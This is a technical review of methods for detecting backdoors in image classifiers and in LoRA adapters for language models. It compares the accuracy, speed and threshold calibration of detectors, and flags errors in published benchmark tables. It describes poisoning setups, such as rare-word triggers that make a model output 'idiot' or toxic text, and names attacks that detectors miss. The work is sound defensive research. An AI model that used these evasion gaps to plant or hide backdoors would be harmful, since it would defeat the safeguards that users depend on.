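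ICSI also found that accuracy fell as the models grew, with the dataset and the type of trigger held fixed. A large network can spread a backdoor over many tiny changes, but it also yields more features, so the classifier needs more examples. The experiment doesn't show how much each effect contributes. Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis works best on smaller models with reference sets, and that trigger reconstruction was arguably the programme's most successful method, especially as models grew.

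In the April 2024 language-model round, two detectors that run the model had an AUC of 1.00. One was BAIT, which looks for the attacker's response instead of the trigger. It adds each token (a word or part of a word) in the model's vocabulary to ordinary prompts as a possible first token of the response, and checks whether the model continues with the same text every time.

These perfect scores depend partly on how well the backdoors work. That round included only backdoored models whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time. The organisers later tested the four best detectors, all with an AUC of 1.00, on 12 models with less reliable triggers, and the worst result was close to chance. Weaker triggers mattered much less in the question-answering round, where the median drop in AUC was less than 0.05.

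### Why the final-layer test doesn't carry over to language models

DQ looks for one unusual class, but a language model's final layer has one row for each token, which in Llama-2-7B means 32,000 rows of 4,096 weights. The attacker usually wants the model to produce a whole sentence or a kind of behaviour, such as insulting the user, so the poisoned examples spread their effect over many rows. The tokens for those rows also occur in ordinary text.

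The rows differ for harmless reasons too. Common tokens are the correct answer far more often than rare ones during training, so their rows receive many more positive updates. Among 32,000 rows, a few harmless ones will probably lie far from the rest.

Fine-tuning often makes DQ useless. Many developers adapt a language model with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter. If the adapter changes only the attention layers, which let the model combine information from different tokens, the final layer stays the same, so DQ would give the same result for a clean adapter and a backdoored one.

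### PEFTGuard: inspecting the adapter

LoRA replaces a layer's output W₀x with W₀x + BAx, where W₀ is the frozen weight matrix and B and A are narrow matrices that together form an adapter. Each query matrix in Llama-2-7B has 4,096 × 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million. A rank-8 adapter for that matrix has a B of 4,096 × 8 and an A of 8 × 4,096, or 65,536 weights. Developers share adapters on the website Hugging Face, where a user can download one and attach it to the original model.

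*PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) trains a classifier to recognise backdoored adapters. It multiplies each adapter's low-rank factors, B and A, so that adapters of any rank give matrices of the same shape. It then stacks the query and value matrices from all 32 attention layers, making 64 matrices with more than a billion entries in total. A convolutional layer condenses the stack, and a few fully connected layers classify the adapter. Inspecting an adapter requires neither the language model nor any text.

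An adapter suits this approach because it contains only the changes that fine-tuning made, which the TrojAI entry had to isolate by subtracting a reference model. All adapters for the same model also refer to the same neurons in the same order, so sorting is unnecessary.

Sun and colleagues built PADBench, a collection of 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters. Its tasks include classifying film reviews and news, answering questions and following instructions. Some triggers were rare words such as "cf" or a fixed sentence. Others changed the text's sentence structure or rewrote it in a biblical style. The attacker poisoned 5% of the training data so that the trigger produced a label such as "positive", the word "idiot" or toxic text.

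Trained on 80% of the adapters and tested on the other 20%, PEFTGuard was between 98.3% and 100% accurate on every combination of dataset and attack for Llama-2-7B. Training a separate classifier for each of six other base models gave accuracies in the same range.

Sun and colleagues compared PEFTGuard with four earlier detectors. On a film-review task with RoBERTa, a smaller language model, PEFTGuard was 99% accurate. MNTD, which trains a classifier on models' internal responses to chosen inputs, reached 88%, and PICCOLO, which searches for trigger words, reached 76%. The other two were at 50%, the same as guessing. Of the four, only MNTD could run on the instruction-following task, where it was 51% accurate and PEFTGuard was 100% accurate. The earlier detectors were designed for models that choose among a few labels.

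When Sun and colleagues replaced the convolutional layer with one that averages neighbouring weights, accuracy on news classification fell from 98.3% to 50%. This suggests that much of the signal lies in patterns of positive and negative changes that cancel out when averaged. The same cancellation limits DQ.

### Attacks missing from the training set

Those results use the same attack for training and testing. The table shows the accuracy on news-classification adapters when the attacks differ.

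| Trained on | Tested on fixed sentence | Tested on rare word | Tested on sentence structure | Tested on biblical style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | 98.3% | 54.3% | 54.3% | 64.3% |
| Rare word | 50.0% | 100% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Sentence structure | 61.3% | 56.7% | 99.3% | 95.3% |
| Biblical style | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 100% |

In 11 of the 12 cases with an unfamiliar attack, accuracy was below 65%. The AUC was between 0.66 and 0.99, so the classifier still tended to rank backdoored adapters above clean ones. A different threshold might therefore recover some of the lost accuracy.

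Training on three attacks at once worked much better. Sun and colleagues added a training objective that groups adapters with the same label, and averaged the parameters of three classifiers. Accuracy on the fourth, unseen attack was then between 90% and 95%. This is a fairly easy test of transfer, because all the adapters shared a base model and a dataset.

Changes to the fine-tuning method mattered less, except with AdaLoRA. A classifier trained on LoRA adapters was at least 99% accurate on adapters from three other LoRA variants. On AdaLoRA adapters, its accuracy was 50% and its AUC was 0, so it ranked every clean adapter as more suspicious than every backdoored one. Sun and colleagues suggest that AdaLoRA may change the pattern a backdoor leaves because it adjusts the rank during training. A classifier trained on AdaLoRA adapters made no errors on them.

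### Smaller measurements, and a trigger read from the weights

A classifier may not need a billion inputs. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) summarises an adapter in 20 numbers, five statistics of the singular values for each of four kinds of attention matrix. A logistic regression on these numbers made no errors on unseen adapters for Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B. The adapters covered several tasks, including code and question answering.

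*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) uses a single number, based on the overall size of the adapter's matrices, which the defender compares with a published baseline. For an adapter with 196 modules, the calculation takes less than a second on one processor core. An unusual value doesn't reveal the trigger, so the paper recommends then testing the model on prompts. The method fails if someone has merged the adapter into the model's weights and the changes are no longer recoverable.

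A detector can sometimes find part of the trigger without running the model. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) uses a fine-tuned model's weights to score every token in the vocabulary, with no labelled collection of models. The top-ranked token belonged to the trigger phrase in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. Both models have only a few hundred million parameters, so it's unclear whether the method would work on much larger ones.

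*Watch the Weights* (2025) also starts from the changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights, but uses them to monitor the model while it is in use. Its method flagged between 93% and 100% of prompts containing a trigger the first time they appeared, with false alarms on less than 1% of ordinary prompts. A defender who wants to know whether a model has a backdoor before anyone uses it would still need another method.

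### What the labelled collection costs

The TrojAI organisers trained more than 28,000 models that they did not use, either because they were spares or because they missed the accuracy criteria. Detectors for small networks need far fewer example models. On simple classifiers of clothing pictures, logistic regression on sorted weights had an AUC above 0.95 after training on 20 models, and up to 0.99 when the test models had a different trigger.

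For language models, PEFTGuard was 97% accurate with 100 training adapters and 100% accurate with 200. Each adapter requires its own fine-tuning run, and a base model with matrices of a different size needs a new classifier trained on a new set of adapters. Sun and colleagues tried shrinking all adapters to a common size. Accuracy stayed high on the models they trained on, but they leave open whether this works on other models.

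Even a well-trained classifier returns only a probability and doesn't give the user a trigger to check. The Perspecta-IUB researchers therefore suggest using the weights to screen models quickly, then running a trigger search on the suspicious ones.

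## Accuracy and detection time on the same models

Screening models by their weights and then running a slow trigger search on the suspicious ones makes sense only if the screening misses few backdoors. In May 2026 Yu and colleagues ran eight detectors on the same 1,350 backdoored and 232 clean image classifiers. In the DFBScanner paper, the same group ran a nearly identical test on 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean models. Gradient-search detectors took minutes or hours per model, while the others took milliseconds.

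### Where the time goes

The cost of a gradient search is roughly

classes × starting points × steps × (one forward pass + one backward pass)

For a ResNet-18 that sorts 64 × 64 images into 200 classes, MM-BD runs 30 searches per class, or 6,000 in all. If each search takes 300 steps, the inspection requires 1.8 million forward passes and as many backward passes. In the version of ResNet-18 that researchers often use for small images, a forward pass at this size takes about 2.2 billion multiplications. A backward pass that only computes gradients for the input takes about as many, so the whole inspection takes around 8 × 10¹⁵ multiplications.

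For the same network, DQ makes one pass over 102,400 weights, arranged in 200 rows of 512. It averages each row and compares the largest, second-largest and smallest averages.

Among the other gradient-based detectors, FreeEagle runs only 400 searches for this model, and only through the later layers. BARBIE also runs 400, but then must find the mixture at which the prediction changes for each of the 39,800 ordered pairs of classes. Neural Cleanse runs only 200, but each step sends a whole batch of real images through the network. HTell runs no searches. If the head is a single layer, each random vector takes 102,400 multiplications, so a thousand take about 100 million.

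The table gives the average time per model in the 2026 tests. The DFBScanner row comes from the DFBScanner paper.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | Traffic signs (43 classes) | TinyImageNet (200 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQ | 0.18 ms | 0.20 ms | 0.37 ms |
| DFBScanner | 1.1 ms | 1.0 ms | 1.1 ms |
| HTell | 8.5 ms | 13 ms | 15 ms |
| MM-BD | 16 s | 65 s | 1,810 s |
| FreeEagle | 66 s | 274 s | 1,778 s |
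| DF-TND | 92 s | 990 s | 40,706 s |
| BARBIE | 177 s | 3,626 s | 19,235 s |
| FeatureRE | 355 s | 2,676 s | 50,835 s |
| Neural Cleanse | 377 s | 4,230 s | Over 24 hours |

Yu and colleagues used the same seven network types and image size for CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, so those two columns differ mainly in the number of classes. With 4.3 times as many classes, MM-BD and FreeEagle both took about four times as long, as the formula predicts. BARBIE took about 20 times as long, which matches the increase in class pairs from 90 to 1,806.

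TinyImageNet has larger images, and one of the four networks that Yu and colleagues trained on it is a vision transformer. MM-BD took at least an hour and a half on each transformer, so it must have averaged about ten minutes or less on the other three networks. That is close to the eight minutes that MM-BD's developers measured for a ResNet-34.

These slow models dominate the overall averages. TinyImageNet models make up a fifth of the benchmark but take 90% of MM-BD's total running time. Yu and colleagues say HTell is more than 30,000 times faster than gradient-based methods, which is true of the averages, but on CIFAR-10 it is about 1,900 times faster than MM-BD.

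DQ and DFBScanner ran on an ordinary Intel processor, while the gradient-based detectors ran on an RTX 3090 graphics card. This favours the gradient-based detectors, which would take much longer without the card. HTell is nearly as fast without it, taking 12 ms on the card and 14 ms on the Intel processor. On a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, HTell took 83 ms and DFBScanner about 5 ms.

The times in the DFBScanner paper leave out loading the model, and the differences among the fast detectors matter less once loading is included. A vision transformer with 86 million four-byte weights takes up about 344 megabytes. Reading it from a disk at one gigabyte per second takes about a third of a second, far longer than DQ, DFBScanner or HTell takes to inspect it.

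At the benchmark's average speeds, screening a thousand uploaded models on one machine would take 71 days with BARBIE, six days with FreeEagle and nearly five with MM-BD. It would take about 12 seconds with HTell and less than a quarter of a second with DQ, plus the time to load the models.

### The May 2026 comparison

Every backdoored model in the main test had one target class and a trigger meant to work on images of all classes. For CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, Yu and colleagues combined seven networks with ten attacks, ranging from patches to warps and triggers that differ from image to image. For TinyImageNet, they used four networks and seven attacks. For handwritten digits, they used two small networks and a patch trigger. A detection counted only if the detector identified the right target class, except for BARBIE, which doesn't identify one.

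| Detector | TPR | FPR | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 56.1% (47.2% in the paper) | 15.1% | Over 24 hours on TinyImageNet |
| FeatureRE | 44.0% | 11.6% | 12,058 s |
| DF-TND | 7.3% | 9.1% | 8,937 s |
| MM-BD | 35.1% | 19.4% | 412 s |
| FreeEagle | 35.0% | 12.5% | 538 s |
| BARBIE | 87.9% | 59.1% | 6,108 s |
| DQ | 57.8% | 15.5% | 0.22 ms |
| HTell | 99.0% | 1.7% | 12 ms |
| DFBScanner (on its own test set) | 97.2% | 1.0% | 1.1 ms |

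BARBIE found far more backdoors than any other older detector, but it also flagged 137 of the 232 clean models. If 20 of a thousand uploads had backdoors, BARBIE would catch about 18 of them and raise 579 false alarms. DQ would catch 12 and raise 152 false alarms. HTell would catch all or nearly all 20 and raise 17.

DQ was about as accurate as the best of the older gradient-based detectors and took a tiny fraction of the time. The similar accuracy is partly due to the mix of models, because 62% of the backdoored ones classify traffic signs, and DQ caught 65% of those. On handwritten digits, DQ caught 3 of 20 backdoored models and flagged 9 of 20 clean ones, while Neural Cleanse made no mistakes. If each of the four datasets counted equally, Neural Cleanse would have a true positive rate of 67% and DQ 44%.

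HTell and DFBScanner are too close to rank, and they were tested on different sets of models. The largest gap between them was on CIFAR-10, where HTell detected 98% of backdoored models and DFBScanner detected 88%. HTell remained accurate on a larger set of 4,850 backdoored and 426 clean models, with a TPR of 99.0% and an FPR of 2.1%.

### Where DQ works and where it fails

DQ's average of 57.8% covers results ranging from near zero to near 100%. In the main test it caught every backdoored GoogLeNet on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, but it failed on PreActResNet-18 and the vision transformer. In the test with eight patch triggers, the detectors' results differ on the same network. The table gives TPR and FPR.

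| Detector | GoogLeNet, CIFAR-10 | GoogLeNet, traffic signs | PreActResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | PreActResNet-18, traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQ | 100% / 10% | 100% / 0% | 0% / 10% | 0% / 10% |
| MM-BD | 6% / 50% | 18% / 10% | 47% / 20% | 95% / 35% |
| BARBIE | 34% / 80% | 100% / 75% | 44% / 60% | 100% / 45% |
| HTell | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 97% / 5% | 95% / 0% |

DQ's failure on PreActResNet-18 fits the explanation that the average weight carries little information when latent features can be negative. MM-BD's performance also varies by network, but in nearly the opposite way, and it works best on a network where DQ finds nothing. Someone who knows the architecture could choose between them, but neither is reliable as a general-purpose test.

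The type of attack matters as much as the network. Yu and colleagues also ran four detectors on models with less common backdoors.

| Attack | Backdoored models | DQ | MM-BD | BARBIE | HTell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive-Patch | 44 | 43 | 5 | 43 | 44 |
| LOTUS | 44 | 6 | 0 | 44 | 43 |
| Bit flips (TBT and HPT) | 40 | 24 | 17 | 40 | 39 |
| DFBA | 64 | 33 | 2 | 64 | 64 |
| Backdoored self-supervised encoder | 120 | 3 | 7 | 108 | 119 |

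Adaptive-Patch hides triggered images among clean ones in the latent features, but the target's row still gathers features of every class. DQ missed only one of the Adaptive-Patch models.

LOTUS divides the images to be poisoned into groups and gives each group its own trigger. The triggers shift the latent features in several directions, and Yu and colleagues conclude that the average weight of the final layer isn't enough to reveal the attack. Bit-flip attacks can lengthen a row without raising its average much, and DQ missed 16 of the 40 bit-flip models.

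DFBA adds a backdoor to a trained model in about 11 milliseconds by changing weights along a path from the input layer to the output. Although DQ's derivation doesn't cover such attacks, DQ detected all 32 backdoored ResNet-18 models. It detected only one of 32 backdoored VGG-16 models, possibly because it misses the attack's changes to the earlier fully connected layers.

In the self-supervised case, DQ has almost nothing to find, because the user trains the final layer on clean pictures.

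Across these five tests, DQ flagged under 2% of the clean models, while BARBIE flagged 34%. At least on these networks, a flag from DQ is therefore much stronger evidence that a model is backdoored than the absence of a flag is that it is clean. The false alarms on handwritten digits suggest that even a flag may not always be reliable.

DQ also misses more backdoored models when less of the training data is poisoned. Across ResNets of three sizes, Yu and colleagues found that DQ detected 43 of 48 backdoored models at a 10% poisoning rate, 40 at 5% and 32 at 1%. On the same models, MM-BD detected 16, 18 and 9, and it wrongly flagged 19 of the 20 clean ResNet-50 models. BARBIE detected fewer backdoored models as the networks grew, from 44 of 48 for ResNet-18 to 13 of 48 for ResNet-50. Yu and colleagues kept its number of search steps fixed and suggest that larger networks need more, which would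 make BARBIE even slower.

For attacks without a single dominant target, BARBIE was the only older detector that Yu and colleagues ran unchanged. It detected 592 of 700 models with all-to-all backdoors but also flagged 120 of 210 clean models. On clean-label attacks, it detected 85 of 88 backdoored models and flagged 9 of 30 clean ones.

### Errors in the published tables

Yu and colleagues built both the benchmark and its two best detectors, HTell and DFBScanner. They set thresholds using models trained by the same procedure as the test models, which helps all the detectors. But they also developed HTell and DFBScanner while looking at models of this kind. They did try to treat the older methods fairly, using the official code and choosing new thresholds for each pair of network and dataset.

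The tables also contain several mistakes. The HTell paper reports that Neural Cleanse has a TPR of 100% on handwritten digits, 52.8% on CIFAR-10, 54.2% on traffic signs and 61.1% on TinyImageNet, but an overall TPR of 47.2%, which is impossible because it is lower than all four results. Weighting the four results by the number of models gives about 56%. The DFBScanner paper reports an overall TPR of 45.3%, but the same calculation gives 58%. Either the overall figures or some of the separate results must be wrong.

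Some numbers seem to have been carried over from one paper to the other. BARBIE's row is identical in both, although the test sets differ. Its 86.19% on CIFAR-10 equals 181 of the 210 models in the HTell paper, but no whole number of the 180 models in the DFBScanner paper gives that percentage. Neural Cleanse's 52.78% on CIFAR-10 equals 95 of 180 models, and no whole number out of 210 gives it. BARBIE's figures therefore come from the HTell test, and at least some of Neural Cleanse's come from the DFBScanner test.

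Both papers use the same numbers of TinyImageNet models and report the same false positive rates and running times for them. Yet four detectors have different true positive rates:

| Detector | TPR in the HTell paper | TPR in the DFBScanner paper |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 61.1% | 69.6% |
| DF-TND | 0.7% | 26.8% |
| FreeEagle | 15.7% | 24.3% |
| MM-BD | 20.0% | 34.3% |

This pattern could arise if one paper counted a detection only when the detector identified the right target, while the other counted any backdoored model that was flagged. The false positive rate would be the same under both rules because clean models have no target. Whatever the cause, the scores of these four detectors on this dataset are uncertain by about 10 to 25 percentage points.

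Yu and colleagues also shortened the searches of Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and DF-TND on traffic signs and TinyImageNet by examining only the suspected target class, which they say hardly affected accuracy. The accuracy figures come from these shortened searches, but the running times are for a full search of all classes. Neural Cleanse normally needs the masks of the other classes to judge whether one is unusually small, so its scores on these two datasets deserve extra caution.

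DQ's TPR also differs between the papers, at 57.8% and 64.1%. The DFBScanner test leaves out SqueezeNet. If the other models were the same in both tests, DQ caught only 11 of the 150 backdoored SqueezeNet models and flagged all 13 of the clean ones for traffic signs. SqueezeNet alone would then account for the whole difference.

None of these errors is large enough to close the gap between the older detectors and the two new ones, but they make it unwise to rank MM-BD, FreeEagle and FeatureRE by differences of a few points.

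### Conflicts with earlier results

FreeEagle detected 99% of the traffic-sign models with all-to-one patches in its developers' experiments, at an FPR of 3%. In the 2026 test it detected 44% of the traffic-sign models, at an FPR of 12%. The developers' figure covers only GoogLeNet and one kind of trigger, with a threshold chosen for that kind, while the 2026 figure covers seven networks and ten attacks, with one threshold per network for all the attacks.

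When FreeEagle's developers pooled all their models and used a shared threshold, its TPR had already fallen to 65%. They had also poisoned 20% of the training data in the all-to-one attacks, twice the share Yu and colleagues used, which probably made the backdoors easier to detect. These differences can explain a large drop, but not how much each contributed.

MM-BD's results are harder to reconcile. In the paper that introduced it, MM-BD caught all 30 ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10 and backdoored with a noise patch that worked on every class. In tests by Yu and colleagues on the same type of network and dataset, it caught 8 of 32 models with various patches. The search itself seems to have run similarly in both studies, taking 27 seconds in one and 29 in the other on the same type of graphics card.

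The choice of patch may partly explain why results for MM-BD differ. In Yu and colleagues' tests, MM-BD caught every model except the GoogLeNets when the trigger was one of their eight patches, but only 4 of 20 when it was another. Su and colleagues used a standard BadNets trigger and measured a perfect AUC for MM-BD on PreActResNet-18. Yu and colleagues trained their models with the same public toolkit, but MM-BD caught only about half of their PreActResNet-18 models. A poorly placed threshold could also account for some of the misses, since AUC doesn't depend on a threshold.

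*LoRA as Oracle* (January 2026), which presents a rival detector, also tested MM-BD. MM-BD named the right target class for 80% of the models overall, but its accuracy on traffic signs was only 0% to 50%, depending on the network. The test used a poisoning rate of 20% and checked only whether the class MM-BD ranked most suspicious was the right one. MM-BD can thus often identify the right class even when its outlier test fails, but more than one research group has found it weak on some networks.

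BARBIE's false alarm rate was below 4% in the main tests by Zhang and colleagues but 59% on the more varied clean models of the 2026 benchmark. In the self-supervised test, where Yu and colleagues gave BARBIE 40 new clean classifiers of the same kind to learn from, it flagged only 6 of 60 clean models. BARBIE remained able to find backdoors in both cases.

DQ scored 58% on the 2026 benchmark, down from the 98% that Fields and colleagues reported for polygon triggers. The network families they tested normally have latent features that are never negative, whereas the benchmark includes several networks whose features can be positive or negative.

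Running times conflict as well, sometimes by more than accuracy does. The table gives the average seconds per model.

| Test | Neural Cleanse, CIFAR-10 | Neural Cleanse, traffic signs | MM-BD, CIFAR-10 | MM-BD, traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-BD's original experiments | 308 | 413 | 27 | 37 |
| FreeEagle's original experiments | 4,412 | 36,124 | – | – |
| Su and colleagues | 243 | 629 | 75 | 335 |
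| Yu and colleagues | 377 | 4,230 | 16 | 65 |

Neural Cleanse took between seven minutes and ten hours on traffic-sign models. Su and colleagues used an RTX A6000 and the others an RTX 3090, but two tests on the same type of card still differed 88-fold. The networks differed, and Neural Cleanse's time also depends on how many pictures and steps the tester allows. FreeEagle's developers gave Neural Cleanse the full training set, while MM-BD's developers gave it ten pictures per class on CIFAR-10 and one per class on traffic signs.

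Even the speed ranking of two detectors can change between experiments. DF-TND was faster than FreeEagle on all four datasets in the FreeEagle experiments, but slower on all four in the 2026 benchmark, where it took 990 seconds on traffic signs and FreeEagle took 274. The original DF-TND doesn't search class by class, but Yu and colleagues list it among the methods whose times cover a search of every class. Such a search would make it far slower when there are many classes.

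## What data-free detectors still need: thresholds and reference models

"Data-free" describes only the inspection of a finished model. The defender still has to decide how unusual a score must be to count as a sign of a backdoor, and most data-free detectors set this threshold using reference models, which need training images. The running times in the 2026 comparison cover only the inspection and leave out this preparation, which for some detectors means training hundreds of models.

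### What the defender prepares

The table lists the detectors roughly in order of how much preparation they took in their developers' own tests.

| Detector | Reference models | What they determine |
|---|---|---|
| MM-BD | None | Nothing, because the threshold is always a p-value of 0.05 |
| DQ | None with printed critical values | A better threshold, if the defender has any |
| BARBIE | 60 clean per dataset | The normal range of each indicator |
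| FreeEagle | 30% of the models trained for each setting, such as 60 clean and 60 backdoored for one trigger on CIFAR-10 | The threshold |
| HTell | 85 clean and 485 backdoored | The type of random probe, the statistic and the threshold |
| DFBScanner | 160 clean and 864 backdoored | The indicators, the average clean scores and the threshold |

FreeEagle needs less than the table suggests, because Fu and colleagues set its threshold by the false positive rate alone, so the backdoored reference models don't affect it. Zhang and colleagues assume that a defender using BARBIE has access only to the model under inspection, but the method also requires 60 clean models, which someone has to train.

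The figure of 864 for DFBScanner may be too high, because elsewhere in the paper Yu and colleagues describe two backdoored reference models for each combination of attack, network and dataset, which would make 300.

DFBScanner's reference models must have the same classes as the suspect model, so checking a traffic-sign classifier requires labelled pictures of traffic signs to train them. A site checking a classifier for a rare disease would therefore need the pictures it couldn't get. A public dataset for a similar task might be enough to set HTell's threshold, which is a single number, but Yu and colleagues calibrated and tested it on the same four datasets.

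Training the reference models also takes time. Wang and colleagues needed 35 minutes to train an ordinary CIFAR-10 model. At that rate, HTell's 570 reference models would take two weeks on one graphics card, and DFBScanner's 1,024 would take 25 days. The defender does this only once for each kind of model, so the training time per inspection is small for someone who screens thousands of similar models but large for someone who checks only one.

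### How many clean models a threshold needs

Wang and colleagues designed MM-BD to work without clean reference models, but they acknowledge that having some would make detection easier, because the defender could set a conformal threshold. The defender compares the suspect's score with the scores of n clean models and flags the suspect if its score is the highest. If the suspect is also clean and comes from the same source, each of the n + 1 models is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance of a false positive is 1/(n + 1). Nineteen clean models give a false positive rate of 5%, and 99 give 1%. This works for any detector that produces a score, whatever the scores' distribution.

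HTell has far fewer, with 85 clean reference models covering 20 combinations of dataset and network, or about four each. It sets its threshold to catch as many backdoored reference models as possible while flagging fewer than 5% of the clean ones. With four clean models, that means flagging none of them. A threshold just above the highest of four clean scores would, on average, falsely flag one new clean model in five.

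Yu and colleagues measured a rate of only 2.1%. The backdoored reference models probably explain the difference. With them, the defender can see where the backdoored scores begin and, if there is a wide gap above the clean scores, put the threshold well inside it.

The backdoored models used to calibrate DFBScanner don't need to cover every attack. When Yu and colleagues calibrated it on a random half of the attacks instead of all of them, its TPR fell from 91.2% to 88.2% on CIFAR-10 and by less than two points on traffic signs and TinyImageNet. PEFTGuard, which learns its own features from labelled examples, did much worse on unfamiliar attacks.

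### Why fixed thresholds drift

A fixed threshold doesn't work everywhere because clean models' scores vary from one setting to another. One reason is that some datasets have a clean class distinctive enough to get an extreme score, the problem that Yang and colleagues tried to fix in MM-BD. A threshold that suits a dataset without such a class will give false alarms on a dataset that has one.

The threshold for Model X-ray, a detector that measures how much of a plane each class covers, can vary widely between datasets. Su and colleagues tested it on a single network type, PreActResNet-18, and flagged models that scored at or below a threshold. For one of the detector's two scores, their best estimate of the threshold was 0.873 on CIFAR-10, 2.040 on traffic signs and 1.194 on CIFAR-100. With the CIFAR-10 threshold, the detector would miss every backdoored traffic-sign model that scored between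 0.873 and 2.040. The threshold also doesn't rise consistently with the number of classes, since it is lower for CIFAR-100's 100 classes than for the 43 traffic-sign classes.

MM-BD's p-value is meant to avoid this problem by adjusting to each model, but its nominal significance level doesn't reliably predict the actual false positive rate. When Wang and colleagues tested MM-BD on CIFAR-10, the false positive rate was 11.3% at thresholds of both 0.05 and 0.02, and 6.7% at 0.01. For their main DQ results, Fields and colleagues used one cutoff for polygon triggers and another for photo-filter triggers instead of the test's tabulated critical values.

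Yu and colleagues retuned the competing detectors' thresholds for the 2026 comparison in the HTell paper because the fixed thresholds of Neural Cleanse, DQ and MM-BD stopped being the best ones as soon as the network or dataset changed. This tuning used 150 clean and 1,455 backdoored models, more than were used for HTell itself. MM-BD therefore scored poorly even with tuning that its developers say it doesn't need.

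The tuning may have had a side effect. Yu and colleagues set DFBScanner's threshold to maximise the F1 score, which is

F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of backdoored models caught, FP the number of clean models flagged and FN the number of backdoored models missed. Among 864 backdoored and 160 clean models, a detector that flags everything has an F1 of 1,728/1,888, or 0.92. False alarms hardly count when clean models are so rare. In a collection where one model in 100 has a backdoor, the same detector would have an F1 of 0.02. If the researchers tuned the rivals in the same way, some of the rivals' double-digit false positive rates may come from the tuning.

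*Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) instead picks the threshold that maximises TPR − FPR, known as Youden's J. An inspecting authority keeps a pool of clean and poisoned models and scores a suspect by its median distance from the clean ones. Flagging every model gives a J of zero, whatever the mix of clean and poisoned models. But a one-point rise in the FPR lowers J by the same amount as a one-point fall in the TPR, and when 99 models in 100 are clean, the rise in the FPR affects 99 times as many models.

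### Collections that may already contain backdoors

A defender who downloads a batch of models for the same task has something like a reference set, except that some of the models may have backdoors. Yu and colleagues tested DFBScanner in this situation. For each of 18 combinations of network and dataset, they mixed one, two or three backdoored models with 11 to 25 clean ones. They compared each model's list of class scores with those of the other models and flagged the models whose average similarity to the rest was unusually low.

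| Backdoored models per combination | Backdoored models caught | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 of 18 | 1 of 382 |
| 2 | 35 of 36 | 1 of 382 |
| 3 | 51 of 54 | 0 of 382 |

With trusted reference models, the same detector flagged 4.2% of 382 clean models. It may have done better without them because each combination contained more clean models than the roughly nine in the original reference set, and because the clean models in each combination were themselves being inspected. However, the clean models all came from one training procedure, so they resembled each other more than uploads from strangers would. The paper also mentions dropping only the threshold and the clean average, so the indicators may still have been chosen using reference models.

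Yu and colleagues tested HTell without a threshold, ranking the models by score. They mixed 10 to 100 backdoored models with clean ones, usually 100 clean ones, and measured average precision. For each backdoored model, this metric takes the share of models ranked at or above it that have backdoors, then averages those shares. If the only three backdoored models rank first, second and fourth, the shares are 1, 1 and 3/4, and the average precision is about 92%.

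On CIFAR-10, the ranking scored 100% for GoogLeNet and SqueezeNet and between 91% and 97% for EfficientNet and ResNet-18. On traffic signs, it scored above 99% for all four networks. The lowest score, 91.5%, was for ResNet-18 with only 10 backdoored models among 100 clean ones, where a random ranking would score about 9%. The ranking doesn't give the defender a cutoff, but a defender with time to check 20 models could check the 20 ranked most suspicious. Each ranking covers a single type of network, and the test left out PreActResNet-18, for which HTell uses a different statistic.

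### When one model in 100 has a backdoor

Suppose a site holds 10,000 models and 100 of them have backdoors. The share π of backdoored models is then 0.01, and the probability that a flagged model really has a backdoor is

π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR)

The table applies the rates that Yu and colleagues published in May 2026 for each detector's test with one target class.

| Detector | Backdoored models flagged (of 100) | Clean models flagged (of 9,900) | Flags that are right |
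|---|---|---|---|
| BARBIE | 88 | 5,846 | 1.5% |
| DQ | 58 | 1,535 | 4% |
| DFBScanner, full benchmark | 97 | 415 | 19% |
| HTell, full benchmark | 99 | 209 | 32% |
| DFBScanner, small benchmark | 97 | 94 | 51% |

Before any inspection, each model has a 1% chance of being backdoored. A flag from BARBIE raises that to 1.5%, which is hardly worth acting on. Even with the best result in the table, about half the flagged models are clean.

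DFBScanner's two results differ this much because its false positive rate was more than four times as high on the full benchmark as on the small one. The two false alarms on the small benchmark are compatible with an underlying false positive rate of about 0.1% to 3.4%. On that evidence alone, the share of flagged models that have backdoors could be anywhere from 22% to 89%.

For 90% of its flags to be correct, a detector with HTell's TPR would need a false positive rate of about 0.11%. To show a rate that low with reasonable confidence, a tester would need to run it on about 2,700 clean models with no false alarms, and HTell's larger test had 426.

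A pass is much more informative. When HTell passes a model, the chance that it has a backdoor falls from one in 100 to about one in 10,000, while a pass from DQ lowers it only to one in 200. Flags become even less reliable if backdoors are rarer than assumed here. At one backdoored model in 1,000, a flag from HTell would be right less than 5% of the time.

### A quick scan, then a slow check

A site could use a fast detector to discard most of the models and then inspect the rest more closely. HTell would scan the 10,000 models in about two minutes, plus loading time, and leave 308, which FreeEagle could inspect in two days instead of two months.

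The first scan should miss as few backdoored models as possible, because the second scan checks only the models the first one flags. Running DQ first would miss 42 of the 100 backdoored models. The site could even loosen the first scan's threshold, since the second scan can remove the extra false alarms.

The harder problem is finding a good second detector. FreeEagle, with a TPR of 35% and an FPR of 12.5%, would reduce the 308 flagged models to about 61. Of these, 57% would have backdoors, but the site would have cleared 64 backdoored models that HTell had caught. DFBScanner would do much better, leaving about 96 backdoored and nine clean models, if its mistakes were independent of HTell's. They may not be, because both detectors examine the head, and a harmless model with an odd final layer could easily set off both.

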